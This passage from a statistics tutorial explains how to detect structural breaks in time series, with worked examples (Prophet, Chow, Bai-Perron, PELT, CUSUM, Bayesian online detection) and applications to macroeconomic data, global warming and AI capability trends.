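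Shorter histories make the problem worse. With only two occurrences, the pattern can absorb half of the error, and with one, it can absorb nearly all of it except the sharpest movements. In a related example from Facebook, a group of extreme values in June 2015 distorts the yearly pattern, so the error returns every year in the forecast.

### Why retuning does not solve the problem

The table shows the two examples with the adjustments that Facebook offers for the penalty and the candidates. The figures are approximate, come from the same simplified calculations, and leave out the yearly pattern.

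| Setting | Drop on day 500: fitted ramp | Drop on day 500: forecast for day 1,300 | Drop on day 850: forecast for day 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | None | 60 ± 6 | 60 |
| Default | 77 days | 60 ± 33 | 25 |
| τ = 0.5 | 32 days | 60 ± 79 | 25 |
| Candidates over the first 90% | 77 days | 60 ± 33 | 54 |
| 250 candidates | 77 days | 60 ± 13 | 23 |
| True date as the only candidate | One straight line | 32 ± 14 | 10 |

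Raising τ tenfold makes the ramp steeper, but the 32-day spacing between candidate changepoints keeps it from shortening to 24 days. The fit to the history looks better on a plot, but the steeper ramp has larger bends, so the forecast interval more than doubles in width and includes negative sales. A larger τ changes almost nothing for the late drop, because the penalty was not what kept the line from levelling off.

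**A wider range** is the only option in the table that largely repairs the late forecast. With candidates up to day 900, the trend can level off after the drop. The penalty still leaves it falling by about 0.04 a day, which is why the forecast is 54 and not 60. The repair also depends on the date of the drop. If the competitor had opened on day 950, the last candidate would again come before the drop, and the forecast for day 1,100 would be about 10. Extending the range to the end of the data would risk basing the final slope on a few noisy days, which Prophet's default guards against.

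Increasing the number of candidate changepoints from 25 to 250 leaves the ramp just as long, because the penalty determines its length. The forecast interval narrows because Prophet averages the two bends over 250 dates instead of 25, which makes λ ten times smaller. Prophet also simulates bends more often, but this only partly makes up for the smaller λ. The number of unused dates shouldn't affect how uncertain the shop is about its future sales.

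Entering the true date of the jump as the only candidate changepoint produces the worst forecasts in the table. A ramp needs two bends, and a single date allows only one. For the drop on day 500, a bend on that day does not improve the fit, because the data before and after it are mirror images. Prophet therefore fits a straight line that falls by 0.06 a day, and the interval for day 1,300 runs from 18 to 46. Facebook also suggests adding known dates to the automatic ones. This avoids the straight line but leaves the ramp, because the penalty is the same.

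A user could enter two dates, days 499 and 500, so that the trend could fall within a day. At the default τ, Prophet would not use them, because the penalty on two sharp bends outweighs the better fit. With τ = 5, a hundred times the default, the trend would drop by about 38 of the 40 items. But Prophet would then simulate future bends of the same size. In about 45% of its simulated futures, the trend would start rising or falling within 300 days, by an average of 38 items a day.

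The opposite approach is to allow no bends in the trend. Facebook's page *Saving models* describes a flat trend for series without a trend of their own. For the drop on day 500, the flat trend would be the average of the whole history, 80, which is 20 above the new level of 60. The page warns that any real movement in the trend then counts as noise. The estimated noise would rise from 5 to about 21, giving an interval of 80 ± 26. That interval only just includes 60, and the forecast of 80 is a level of sales the shop has never had.

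## Telling a jump from a bend, a passing shock or a curve

No setting in Prophet corrects a trend line of the wrong shape, so an analyst first has to work out what shape the change took. Analysts usually fit several models, penalise each one for its extra flexibility, and ask what outside event could have caused each kind of change. With a few years of data on both sides of the date of the change, this often identifies a jump. Telling a sharp bend from a smooth curve is much harder, and is a recurring problem in recent disputes about global warming and AI progress.

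### Comparing rival models

Suppose a bridge introduces a toll after 60 months of traffic records. Daily traffic drops by 10,000 vehicles and stays lower, but its trend is otherwise straight. The analyst has 24 months of figures since the toll, and ordinary monthly swings have a standard deviation of 5,000 vehicles.

The first step is to fit a straight line to only the 60 months before the toll, extend it over the months after, and plot the residuals for the whole period. After a level shift, the residuals stay in a flat band around 10,000 vehicles below zero. After a slope change, they start near zero and move steadily away, while after a temporary shock they jump away from zero and then return. If the trend is a smooth curve, the residuals also curve before the toll, which the toll can't have caused. The extended line is typically off by about 2,000 vehicles after 24 months, so a slight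 drift in the residuals is not evidence of a bend.

The next step is to fit each rival model to all 84 months. The table shows how much each model would reduce the sum of squared errors compared with a single straight line, divided by the noise variance. These figures exclude the reduction of about 1 that each extra parameter brings by chance. The last column subtracts the BIC penalty of log(84), or about 4.4, for each extra parameter.

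| Model | Extra parameters | Improvement | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift at the toll | 1 | 26.6 | 22.2 |
| Level shift and slope change | 2 | 26.6 | 17.7 |
| Smooth curve (parabola) | 1 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Slope change on the best date | 2 | 15.9 | 7.1 |
| Slope change at the toll | 1 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Shock fading by 30% a month | 1 | 4.3 | −0.1 |

The level shift clearly fits best. The best date for a bend is 13 months before the toll, just as Prophet's ramp began before the shop's sales fell. If a fitted bend comes shortly before a known event, the analyst should therefore try a jump at the event.

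A fair comparison also penalizes choosing the date from the data. If the analyst had tried every month and kept the best, the date should count as a second parameter, which would lower the level shift's score to 17.7. Formal tests make a similar adjustment. For a shift in the mean on a date fixed in advance, the 5% critical value is 3.84. It rises to about 8.7 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the sample for the date, because the largest of many chance results tends to be larger than a single one picked in advance.

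Boldea and Hall recommend finding the critical value by bootstrap. The analyst fits the model without a break, multiplies its residuals by random numbers to create artificial series, and repeats the whole search on each one. This shows how large the best statistic tends to be when nothing has changed. Published tables assume a constant variance, but most macroeconomic series became less variable after 1984.

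Finally, the analyst asks what could have caused each shape. A toll applies in full from its first day, which fits a jump, while a housing estate that fills up over several years would suggest a gradual change. Knowing the possible causes matters most when the scores are close.

### The 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock

Leaving out a break can make a stable series look like a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus a fixed drift and a random shock. Shocks to a random walk never fade, so after a recession the forecast for output starts from the new low point, whereas if output fluctuates around a trend line, the forecast returns to that line.

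The shop in the previous section illustrates the confusion. Apart from the drop of 40 items on day 500, its daily sales were independent of each other, with noise of σ = 5. If an analyst fits one straight line to all 1,000 days, the residuals contain the noise plus a pattern left over from the drop. A jump of size w halfway through leaves a pattern with variance w²/16, so the correlation between one day's residual and the next is about

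(w²/16) / (w²/16 + σ²) = 100/125 = 0.8

The true correlation is zero, and a random walk would give a correlation close to 1. With a slope change, the leftover pattern grows as the series gets longer but the noise does not, so the estimated correlation approaches 1.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that economists had made this mistake with most US macroeconomic series. In 1982, Nelson and Plosser had tested 14 long annual series, including output, wages and prices, and could not reject a random walk for 13 of them. Perron allowed each of these series a level shift at the 1929 stock market crash, and let the slope change too for real wages and share prices. Perron also tested postwar quarterly output, allowing a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock, after which growth slowed. With these breaks included, Perron rejected the random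 walk for 11 of the 14 annual series and for quarterly output. On this reading, the crash and the oil shock were the only shocks with permanent effects.

Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis*, objected that Perron had picked the break dates after seeing the data. They searched each series for the date most favourable to a trend with a break, and made the test stricter to allow for the search. To reject a random walk at the 5% level, Perron's test statistic had to fall below −3.76 for a level shift halfway through the sample, while theirs had to fall below −4.80.

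For most of the annual series the search chose 1929 anyway, so the stricter threshold accounts for most of the change in results. Zivot and Andrews no longer rejected a random walk for several annual series or for postwar quarterly output. They still firmly rejected it for annual real output, nominal output and industrial production. But their null hypothesis is a random walk with no break, so the test could also reject when the series is a random walk with one large jump.

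The right threshold depends on whether an economist would have chosen 1929 as the break date without looking at these series. The crash is an obvious candidate in any history of the period, which favours Perron's threshold. But it is famous partly because output collapsed afterwards, so the choice was not independent of the data.

### Why a break test cannot show that a change was abrupt

Even a test that correctly allows for the search only shows that a parameter did not stay constant. Elliott and Müller (2006), in *Efficient Tests for General Persistent Time Variation in Regression Coefficients*, considered many ways a coefficient could move, including relatively few breaks, many small breaks and smooth transitions. They proved that the best tests against all of these are equivalent in large samples. Knowing the true pattern would therefore not help an analyst build a more powerful test,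 and a rejection is very little help in deciding which pattern occurred.

A jump halfway through a series has a correlation of 0.87 with a steady rise throughout it. If the series actually rises steadily, a test designed for the jump will on average produce a statistic 87% as large as that of a test designed for the rise. Hudecová and Kirch (2025), in *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data*, build tests for abrupt and gradual changes in yearly curves, such as each year's weekly butterfly counts at an English site. They expect a test to work best when its assumed shape is close to the true one, but note that it can also detect other shapes.

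Vera-Valdés (2026) reports a similar result for trends in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*. A standard break test fits one line to the whole series, then fits separate lines before and after each candidate date. It rejects a constant trend if splitting the sample removes a large enough share of the squared error. If the true trend is straight, this share shrinks to zero as the series grows. Vera-Valdés proves that if the trend keeps curving upward, the share stays above a fixed minimum at every candidate date, so with enough data the test will almost certainly report a break that does not exist.

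The effect is large for a parabola. Its vertical distance from the best straight line is proportional to the square of the length of the stretch, so halving the stretch cuts the average squared error to 1/16. Ignoring noise, splitting the series in the middle therefore removes 94% of the squared error, and even a split only 15% of the way through removes 56%.

For a parabola, the best split is always in the middle of the sample, so ten more years of data move the estimated date by five years. The date of a real break should stay roughly the same. An analyst can check whether the date moves by re-estimating it without the last few years of data.

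Tests for curvature have the same weakness. Once the linear trend is removed, two straight lines that meet at a bend halfway through the series have a correlation of 0.97 with a parabola. A test for a curve will therefore usually reject a constant growth rate even when the trend has a sharp bend rather than a curve.

### Has global warming accelerated?

The planet has warmed since the 1970s, but researchers disagree about whether the rate has recently risen. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu and colleagues, 2024) tested temperature records up to 2023 for a change in trend and found none after the 1970s in most of them. Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that the warming rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for their methods to detect the change.

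With one more year of data, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, reached the opposite conclusion with more than 98% confidence. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*, they fitted both a parabola and a trend made of straight segments, and estimated the date of any change from the data. *Global Warming Accelerated in Past Decade, Study Finds* (2026), an Earth.Org news report, puts their estimates of warming at about 0.35°C in the decade to 2025 and less than 0.2°C per decade from 1970 to 2015.

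Much of the disagreement comes from temporary shocks. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raises global temperatures for some months and then fades. In Vera-Valdés's models, each unit of the El Niño index adds 0.08 to 0.10°C three months later. A strong episode, with an index of about 2, can add nearly as much as a decade of warming at the old rate. Foster and Rahmstorf removed such natural variation before testing. Vera-Valdés tested for acceleration in five temperature datasets month by month as the record grew, adjusting for the repeated testing. When the models left out El Niño and the solar cycle, none of the 2,160 tests using either of two curved trends was significant.

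With those terms included, both curves, a parabola and t·log(t), are significant in all five datasets in a single test on data from 1970 to 2025. The t·log(t) curve bends less over time. A third version also estimates the curve's exponent. The estimated rate of warming today depends heavily on which of the three an analyst uses. The table gives the range of estimates across the datasets, in °C per decade.

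| Trend | Rate in 1980 | Rate in 2000 | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.20–0.22 |
| t·log(t) | 0.13–0.16 | 0.21–0.23 | 0.25–0.28 |
| Parabola | 0.13–0.16 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Estimated exponent | 0.15–0.17 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.33–0.45 |

The three curves nearly agree in the middle of the record but differ at the end, the part that matters most for a forecast. Extended to 2050, they give warming since the late nineteenth century of 1.96–2.16°C, 2.18–2.38°C and 2.50–3.48°C. Vera-Valdés does not offer these figures as forecasts, because they don't account for emissions. Foster and Rahmstorf consider a parabola good for detecting acceleration but poor for estimating the current rate of warming.

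BIC favours the parabola over t·log(t) by 8 to 22 points, which would normally be strong evidence. But this calculation treats the 672 months as independent, and a warm month is usually followed by another. Allowing for that cuts the evidence for a parabola over a straight line to roughly a quarter of its original size. If the parabola's lead over t·log(t) shrinks by the same proportion, about 2 to 6 points remain.

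The evidence does not settle whether the change was a bend or a curve either. Foster and Rahmstorf date the change to 2013 or 2014. A parabola from 1970 to 2025 would put the best break near 1998, so it does not easily explain their date. The estimated exponents range from 3.4 to 4.7 in four datasets and reach the upper limit of 10 in the fifth, which also places most of the bending late in the record. Either a sharp bend around 2014 or a curve that steepens quickly would produce such late bending.

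Allowing the line to jump makes the question harder still, because the years since 2014 must then determine both a new level and a new slope. If the noise is independent from year to year, the estimated change in slope is nearly 50% more uncertain than when the lines must join. A jump could then account for part of a run of hot years, leaving a smaller estimated change in slope and a lower long-range forecast.

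A test can also detect a change years after it happens. Allowing for repeated tests, t·log(t) first becomes significant in data ending in July 2023 for NOAA, September 2023 for GISTEMP and July 2024 for ERA5. It never does for HadCRUT or Berkeley Earth. A change in 2014 would therefore have taken at least nine years to detect. Without the allowance for repeated tests, the first significant results in the three datasets come six to seven and a half years earlier. The estimated exponent gives weaker support, since on the full record it reaches the 5% threshold only in GISTEMP, and only just. Which datasets give significant results also depends on the starting year.

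This is fair evidence against a constant rate but weak evidence about the shape of the change. Others have also been cautious. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, described the position as "some evidence for acceleration", and Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that the researchers Lund and Hausfather are wary of the new trend.

Evidence about causes could help to decide between these shapes. Foster and Rahmstorf mention earlier work that links faster warming partly to a fall in aerosols, tiny airborne particles that cool the planet. A slow clean-up of air pollution would suggest a curve, while the stricter limit on sulphur in ship fuel that took effect in January 2020 would suggest a change on a known date. But that limit came about six years after the estimated bend, and the Potsdam Institute notes that the study did not investigate causes.

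### One line or two for AI progress

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyses a much shorter series, the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. The index combines many AI benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI compared fitting one straight line to the scores with fitting two joined lines. The two lines that fit best met on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

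The two lines had the lower BIC, 47.0 against 50.4, with the date of the change counted as one parameter. With 17 observations, each parameter adds 2.8 to the BIC, so counting one more for the date search would reduce the gap from 3.4 to about 0.6. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The comparison did not include a smooth curve or a jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) filled both gaps by fitting eight kinds of trend to four measures of AI capability and scoring them on later data not used in the fits. Across three of the measures, the best trend was a pair of separate lines, one for most models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as the other. Several smooth curves also did well on individual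 measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two fitted lines were nearly 5 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the shallower one around February 2024. A fit that requires the lines to join therefore has to place the bend months before the first reasoning model, just as it had to place the bend before the toll in the bridge example. The April 2024 date may result from this restriction rather than from a real change that spring.

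Splitting the models by type avoids a search for the date, but Zivot and Andrews's objection to Perron still applies, because Epoch AI knew how the scores had moved when it chose the split. The choice of scale also matters, since stretching one part of a scale can turn a straight line into a curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on the index, and that the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact of measurement.

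### What the first few observations can decide

The museum director in the first section could not tell from a single low year whether the fall would last. Suppose that after a decade at 100,000, with ordinary yearly swings of 5,000, attendance falls to 80,000 and stays at exactly that level. The table shows how many times more probable the figures are under a level shift than under the best-fitting version of each rival explanation (the likelihood ratio).

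| Years at 80,000 | Against a slope change | Against a shock fading by 30% a year | Against a shock fading by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 210 | 68 | 1.1 |

The second low year all but rules out a one-off shock, with a ratio of about 3,000. Ruling out a continuing decline or a quick recovery takes three or four years. Real figures would scatter around 80,000, so the ratios could be much higher or lower. They would also grow more slowly if the fall were smaller, because the logarithm of each ratio is proportional to the square of the fall divided by the noise.

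Some questions take much longer to settle. Even after ten years at 80,000, the ratio against a shock that fades by 5% a year is only about 5. Whether the change is permanent or slowly fading hardly affects a forecast for the next year or two, but it matters when planning a new building with a thirty-year life. After four years, the new growth rate is also still uncertain by about 4,500 visitors a year in either direction, so the director could not yet tell whether the slope changed along with the level.

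## Finding the date of a break, in past data and as data arrive

If an analyst knows in advance when a series may have broken, a single test can check that date. Otherwise the analyst has to compare every possible date and use a stricter threshold, because the best candidate among many dates often looks like a break even in a stable series. With live data, the analyst also has to choose between fast alarms and few false ones. Each of these tasks has dedicated methods, and Prophet is a poor substitute for them. In one well-known benchmark, it scored lower than a method that never reports a break.

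### A known date: the Chow test

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed comparing one regression on the whole series with separate regressions before and after a given date. Suppose a helpline starts a television campaign in week 5 and receives these calls over eight weeks:

10, 12, 11, 11, 19, 21, 20, 20

The test statistic is

F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂)/k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂)/(n − 2k)]

Here RSS is the sum of squared residuals from one line through all n observations, RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums from the two separate lines, and k is the number of parameters in each line. For the eight weeks, RSS is 35.6, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are 1.8 each. Each line has an intercept and a slope, so k is 2 and F = (32.0/2)/(3.6/4) = 17.8. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 6.9 only 5% of the time, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis that the same line holds throughout.

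The test assumes independent errors with the same variance before and after the break. It also assumes that the analyst chose week 5 because of the campaign, not because of the jump in calls.

### Searching for an unknown date

When the date of a break is unknown, the analyst can try splitting the series after each week and see which split fits best. The simplest version assumes a constant level in each segment and measures fit by squared error, the sum of the squared distances between the values and their segment's average. For a split after week 3, the first three values average 11 and have a squared error of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The other five average 18.2 and have a squared error of 66.8, so the total is 68.8.

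| Split after week | Average before | Average after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 15.5 | 15.5 | 166.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 16.3 | 131.4 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 112.0 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 68.8 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 53.9 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 112.0 |
| 7 | 14.9 | 20.0 | 142.9 |

The split after week 4 has the lowest cost, and that is the correct date for the break. But a Chow test for a change in the average would also be significant at the 5% level for splits after weeks 3 and 5, so a significant result does not confirm the date.

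As the bridge example showed, searching for the date raises the 5% critical value for a shift in the mean from 3.84 to about 8.7. An analyst who searched a long, stable series and still used 3.84 would report a false break about 40% of the time.

*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source package that makes this mistake. Its Chow routine tries every date but compares each result with the ordinary F distribution. The package then reports one minus the p-value as the confidence in the break, which makes a chance result look nearly certain.

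Even when a break is real, its date remains uncertain. Boldea and Hall point out that a longer series improves the estimate of the break's relative position, such as 40% of the way through, but not of the date itself. Only observations near the break help to date it, and extending the series adds no more of them. In a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the date of a level shift extends about 11/δ² periods either way, where δ is the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. This gives 11 periods for a jump of one standard deviation and about three for a jump of two.

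### Several breaks: the Bai-Perron method

The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method finds the dates with the lowest total squared error for each number of breaks, then uses tests to choose the number.

Trying every combination would be slow, because there are about 29 million ways to place five breaks in 84 months of data. These combinations use only 3,570 different segments, so the program calculates the cost of each segment once and then finds the best combination by dynamic programming, which reuses the solutions for shorter periods. To find the best two breaks in the first 60 months, for example, it tries each position for the second break, adds the cost of the segment after it to the best one-break cost already calculated for the months before it, and keeps the lowest total.

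The analyst then tests no breaks against one or more. If the test rejects, the next compares one break with two, and so on until a test does not reject. Boldea and Hall suggest running each test at the 1% level when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the overall risk of a false rejection to at most 5%. By convention, each segment must contain at least 15% of the data, which is 13 months in an 84-month series.

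The first test should allow for more than one break, because a test for a single break can miss two opposite ones. Suppose the helpline's campaign lasts only two weeks, and weekly calls are 10, 10, 20, 20, 10, 10. The best single split lowers the total squared error only from 133 to 100, but two splits lower it to zero. Bai and Perron's "double maximum" tests compare no breaks with any number up to a chosen limit.

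### Penalised segmentation: binary segmentation and PELT

Instead of running a series of tests, an analyst can add a fixed penalty for each break and minimise

total cost of the segments + β × number of breaks

In the eight-week example, suppose the noise variance is 1. BIC adds a penalty of log(8), or about 2.1, for each extra parameter. A break adds two parameters, a new level and a date, so the penalty per break, β, is about 4.2.

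Binary segmentation makes the best single split, then treats each part as a new series. The split after week 4 lowers the cost by 162, far more than the penalty. The best further split in either part lowers the cost by only 1.3, so the method stops with one break. It is fast, but it never reconsiders an earlier split. In the two-week campaign with β = 40, it would stop immediately because the total is 100 + 40 = 140 with one break and 133 with none. It would miss the best answer, two breaks with a total of 80.

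PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", finds the best answer for a given cost and penalty. It moves through the series and calculates

F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s + 1, t) + β], with F(0) = −β

Here F(t) is the lowest penalised cost of the data up to time t, and C(s + 1, t) is the cost of a single segment from s + 1 to t. The starting value cancels the penalty for the first segment, because the start of that segment is not a break.

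PELT saves time by discarding starting points that can no longer be part of the best answer. In the eight-week example, a single segment covering weeks 1 to 5 scores 53.2, while a break after week 4 lowers the score to 2 + 0 + 4.2 = 6.2. Even with another break after week 5, the total would be only 10.4, so no later data can make a segment from week 1 through week 5 worthwhile, and PELT drops that option for good. When breaks occur regularly throughout the data, this makes the running time roughly proportional to the length of the series.

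An exact search does not help if the penalty is wrong. Chavelli, Yang and colleagues tested penalties on 592 series in *TSB-SEG* (2026) and found that PELT and binary segmentation were most accurate at about eight times the BIC penalty. Most of those series came from motion sensors and machines, so the same multiple may not suit sales data. The result still suggests trying several penalties and placing the most trust in breaks that are also detected at the higher ones.

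### Each segment needs its own intercept and slope

The cost in the table assumes a constant level within each segment, which is wrong for a series with a trend. If calls grew by 2 a week for eight weeks, a split in the middle would lower the cost from 168 to 40, even though the growth rate stayed the same. A detector using this cost would therefore report false breaks.

Fitting sloped lines but forcing them to meet, as Prophet does, causes the opposite problem. In the original eight-week series, a single straight line leaves a squared error of 35.6. Adding a bend halfway between weeks 4 and 5, where the jump occurs, does not reduce this error at all, and the best single bend, around week 6, reduces it only to about 29. Two separate lines reduce it to 3.6. To find a jump in a series with a trend, an analyst therefore has to let both the intercept and the slope change at each break.

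The Bai-Perron method fits a separate line to each segment if the regression includes a constant and time. PELT and binary segmentation can do the same if the user replaces the default cost with the squared error around a fitted line. Each break then needs three parameters (level, slope and date), so the penalty should rise and short segments become less reliable. Separate lines can still produce false breaks in a smooth curve. The 2026 simulations in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* showed the same problem in a detector that assumes no gradual change between breaks.

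### Autocorrelation creates false breaks

Most of these calculations assume that errors are independent. But in many real series, a high value tends to follow another high value (autocorrelation), so a run of high values can look like a new level.

A common model for correlated errors is e(t) = φ·e(t − 1) + u(t), where u(t) is independent noise. Averages over long stretches then have a variance (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times as large as they would with independent errors. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) gives an estimate of 0.53 for φ in the global temperature record. At that value the variance is 3.3 times as large, and a test that assumes independent errors will produce statistics too large by about the same factor. Even with the stricter threshold of 8.7, it would find a break in more than half of long series that have none.

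The analyst can include φ in the model, use a variance estimate that allows for autocorrelation, or raise the penalty by the same factor. None of these is completely safe, because an undetected jump also makes errors look autocorrelated, as happened with the shop's sales. Grantham and colleagues therefore compare models with more breaks against models with more autocorrelation. An analyst should fit a model with both and check whether the break still improves the fit.

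### How detectors compare with human judgment

Real series rarely come with a list of true breaks, so researchers building benchmarks ask people to mark them. The best-known benchmark, from *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2022), includes 37 real series, such as oil prices, national output and British road casualties. Five annotators marked each series without seeing its name, dates or values. The paper then compares 14 methods, including one that always reports no change.

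A reported break counts as correct if it falls within five periods of a break that an annotator marked. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision (the share of reported breaks that are correct) with recall (the share of marked breaks that the method finds). The table gives average scores for single-variable series.

| Method | Default settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.472 | 0.502 |
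| No change | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |

"No change" scores high partly because the scoring rule counts the start of every series as a correctly found break. If all annotators mark one break, a method that reports none has perfect precision and a recall of one half, for an F1 of 0.67. A method that finds the break but adds three false ones scores 0.57. With default settings, no method did significantly better than "no change".

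Prophet was designed for forecasting, so its result is not surprising. In the shop example, it placed one bend 39 days before the jump and another 39 days after, which would count as two false breaks and one miss, for an F1 of 0.4. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Prophet, because van den Burg and Williams tuned only its maximum number of changepoints.

The "best settings" column is an upper limit for every method because it uses the settings that best match the annotators on each series. An analyst with unmarked data could not know those settings.

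Newer benchmarks mostly support this ranking. Chavelli and colleagues tuned several settings for each method and chose one configuration per dataset. PELT, binary segmentation and a related bottom-up method tied for the best average rank, while Prophet was in the lowest group that still ranked above a method allowing only one break. No detector was best on every dataset, and with bad settings, even the leading methods could do worse than the single-break method.

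*Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) used 1,500 series of software speed measurements marked by 14 experts. Prophet did better here, scoring 0.69 with default settings, close to the average of 0.70 for the 12 methods. With the best settings it scored 0.79, against an average of 0.90. Binary segmentation again came first overall, and 94% of the breaks it reported with default settings were correct.

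Human judgment also limits what these scores can show. For *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) had Mozilla engineers mark changes in 174 series. For 22% of the marked changes, no other annotator of the same series had marked one nearby. Combining four detectors and reporting a break only when three agreed raised F1 to 0.784, compared with 0.740 for the best single detector. Agreement between detectors is a useful check, but weaker evidence when they all share an assumption such as independent errors.

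### Language models as analysts

Two 2026 projects add language models to this process. Lukassen and colleagues combine the votes of ten conventional detectors to find breaks, then ask a language model what might have caused each one. On seven series with well-documented events, such as the September 11 attacks, the vote found six of the seven breaks but also reported four false ones. The language models named the right cause in 10 of 18 attempts on correctly detected breaks. A model may also offer a convincing explanation for a false break, so such an explanation is not evidence that the break is real.

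*EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more control. The model examines the data, chooses a detector, writes and runs code, and revises its approach based on the F1 score on a labelled part of the data. On recordings of dancing bees, a standard test for detectors, the system scored 0.635 with GPT-5.4, while the best single detector scored 0.570.

With three other language models the scores were 0.496, 0.543 and 0.576, so two of the four versions did worse than that detector. The system also had labelled breaks to learn from, while the single detectors ran with settings chosen by hand. The result suggests that an agent can automate tuning when past breaks are known, but a forecaster with one unlabelled sales series doesn't have those labels to learn from.

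### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

A monitor of live data can use only what has arrived so far. E. S. Page introduced one such method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), in 1954 for factory quality control. It adds up deviations from the normal level, so many small ones can together trigger an alarm.

Let z(t) be the latest value minus the normal average, divided by the normal standard deviation. To detect a rise, the program calculates

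S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is subtracted each period so that ordinary noise does not build up. Half the size of the shift that the user wants to catch is a common choice, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A second sum, with the sign of z(t) reversed, detects falls.

Suppose a water company measures the flow into a district each night. The normal average is 200 litres a minute, with a standard deviation of 20. On night 5 a pipe starts to leak 20 litres a minute. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum develops as follows:

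| Night | Flow | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 196 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 228 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 212 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 238 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 204 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 226 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 216 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 232 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 214 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 222 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

The alarm came on night 13, the ninth night of the leak. No night was two standard deviations above normal, so a rule applied to each night separately would probably have missed the leak. The sum was last at zero on night 4, which correctly suggests that the leak began on night 5.

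CUSUM is also the name of a test on past data that adds up deviations from the average of the whole series. For the helpline, this sum reaches −18 after week 4, the correct date of the break. Dividing its size by the overall standard deviation and the square root of 8 gives 1.31, just below the usual 5% threshold of 1.36. The test misses an obvious jump because the jump itself inflates the standard deviation. Using the variation within each segment would avoid this but tends to produce too many false breaks in short series.

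### Bayesian online detection: how long since the last break?

Bayesian online detection calculates probabilities for the "run length", the time since the last break. Two pairs of researchers, Adams and MacKay and Fearnhead and Liu, published the method independently in 2007. After each observation, the program updates every possible run length:

- If the current run continues, its new weight is its old probability × (1 − H) × the probability density of the new value, given the data in that run.
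- If a new run starts, its weight is H × the density of the new value under a broad prior for the new level.

Here H is the chance of a break in any period. The program divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

This example uses the same water company, with H = 1%. It assumes that the normal level is well known and that the level after a break could be anything within several standard deviations of it. One night the flow is three standard deviations above normal. That is very unlikely without a break (density 0.0044) and more likely after one (density 0.080). The weights are 0.99 × 0.0044 = 0.0044 and 0.01 × 0.080 = 0.0008, which gives a break a probability of only 15%. One unusual night is still more likely to be noise because breaks are so rare.

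If the second night is also three standard deviations above normal, the probability that a break happened on the first night rises to 91%. There is a 2% chance that it happened on the second night and an 8% chance that there has been no break. If the second night is exactly normal instead, the probability of no break returns to 98%.

A forecaster can use these probabilities directly instead of waiting for a yes-or-no alarm, but they depend on the assumed noise. With normally distributed noise, a single value six standard deviations from the usual level would count as almost certain evidence of a break, although it might come from a faulty meter. The user also has to choose H and the prior for the new level.

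The score of 0.886 in the earlier table does not measure how quickly the method reacts, because van den Burg and Williams took the most probable set of breaks after the program had processed the whole series. A monitor might date a break very accurately but only several weeks after it happened.

### Faster alarms mean more false ones

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a CUSUM that checks for both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once every 465 periods on average. It takes about 10 periods to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The table shows results for other thresholds, assuming independent, normally distributed noise and a sum that starts at zero when the shift occurs.

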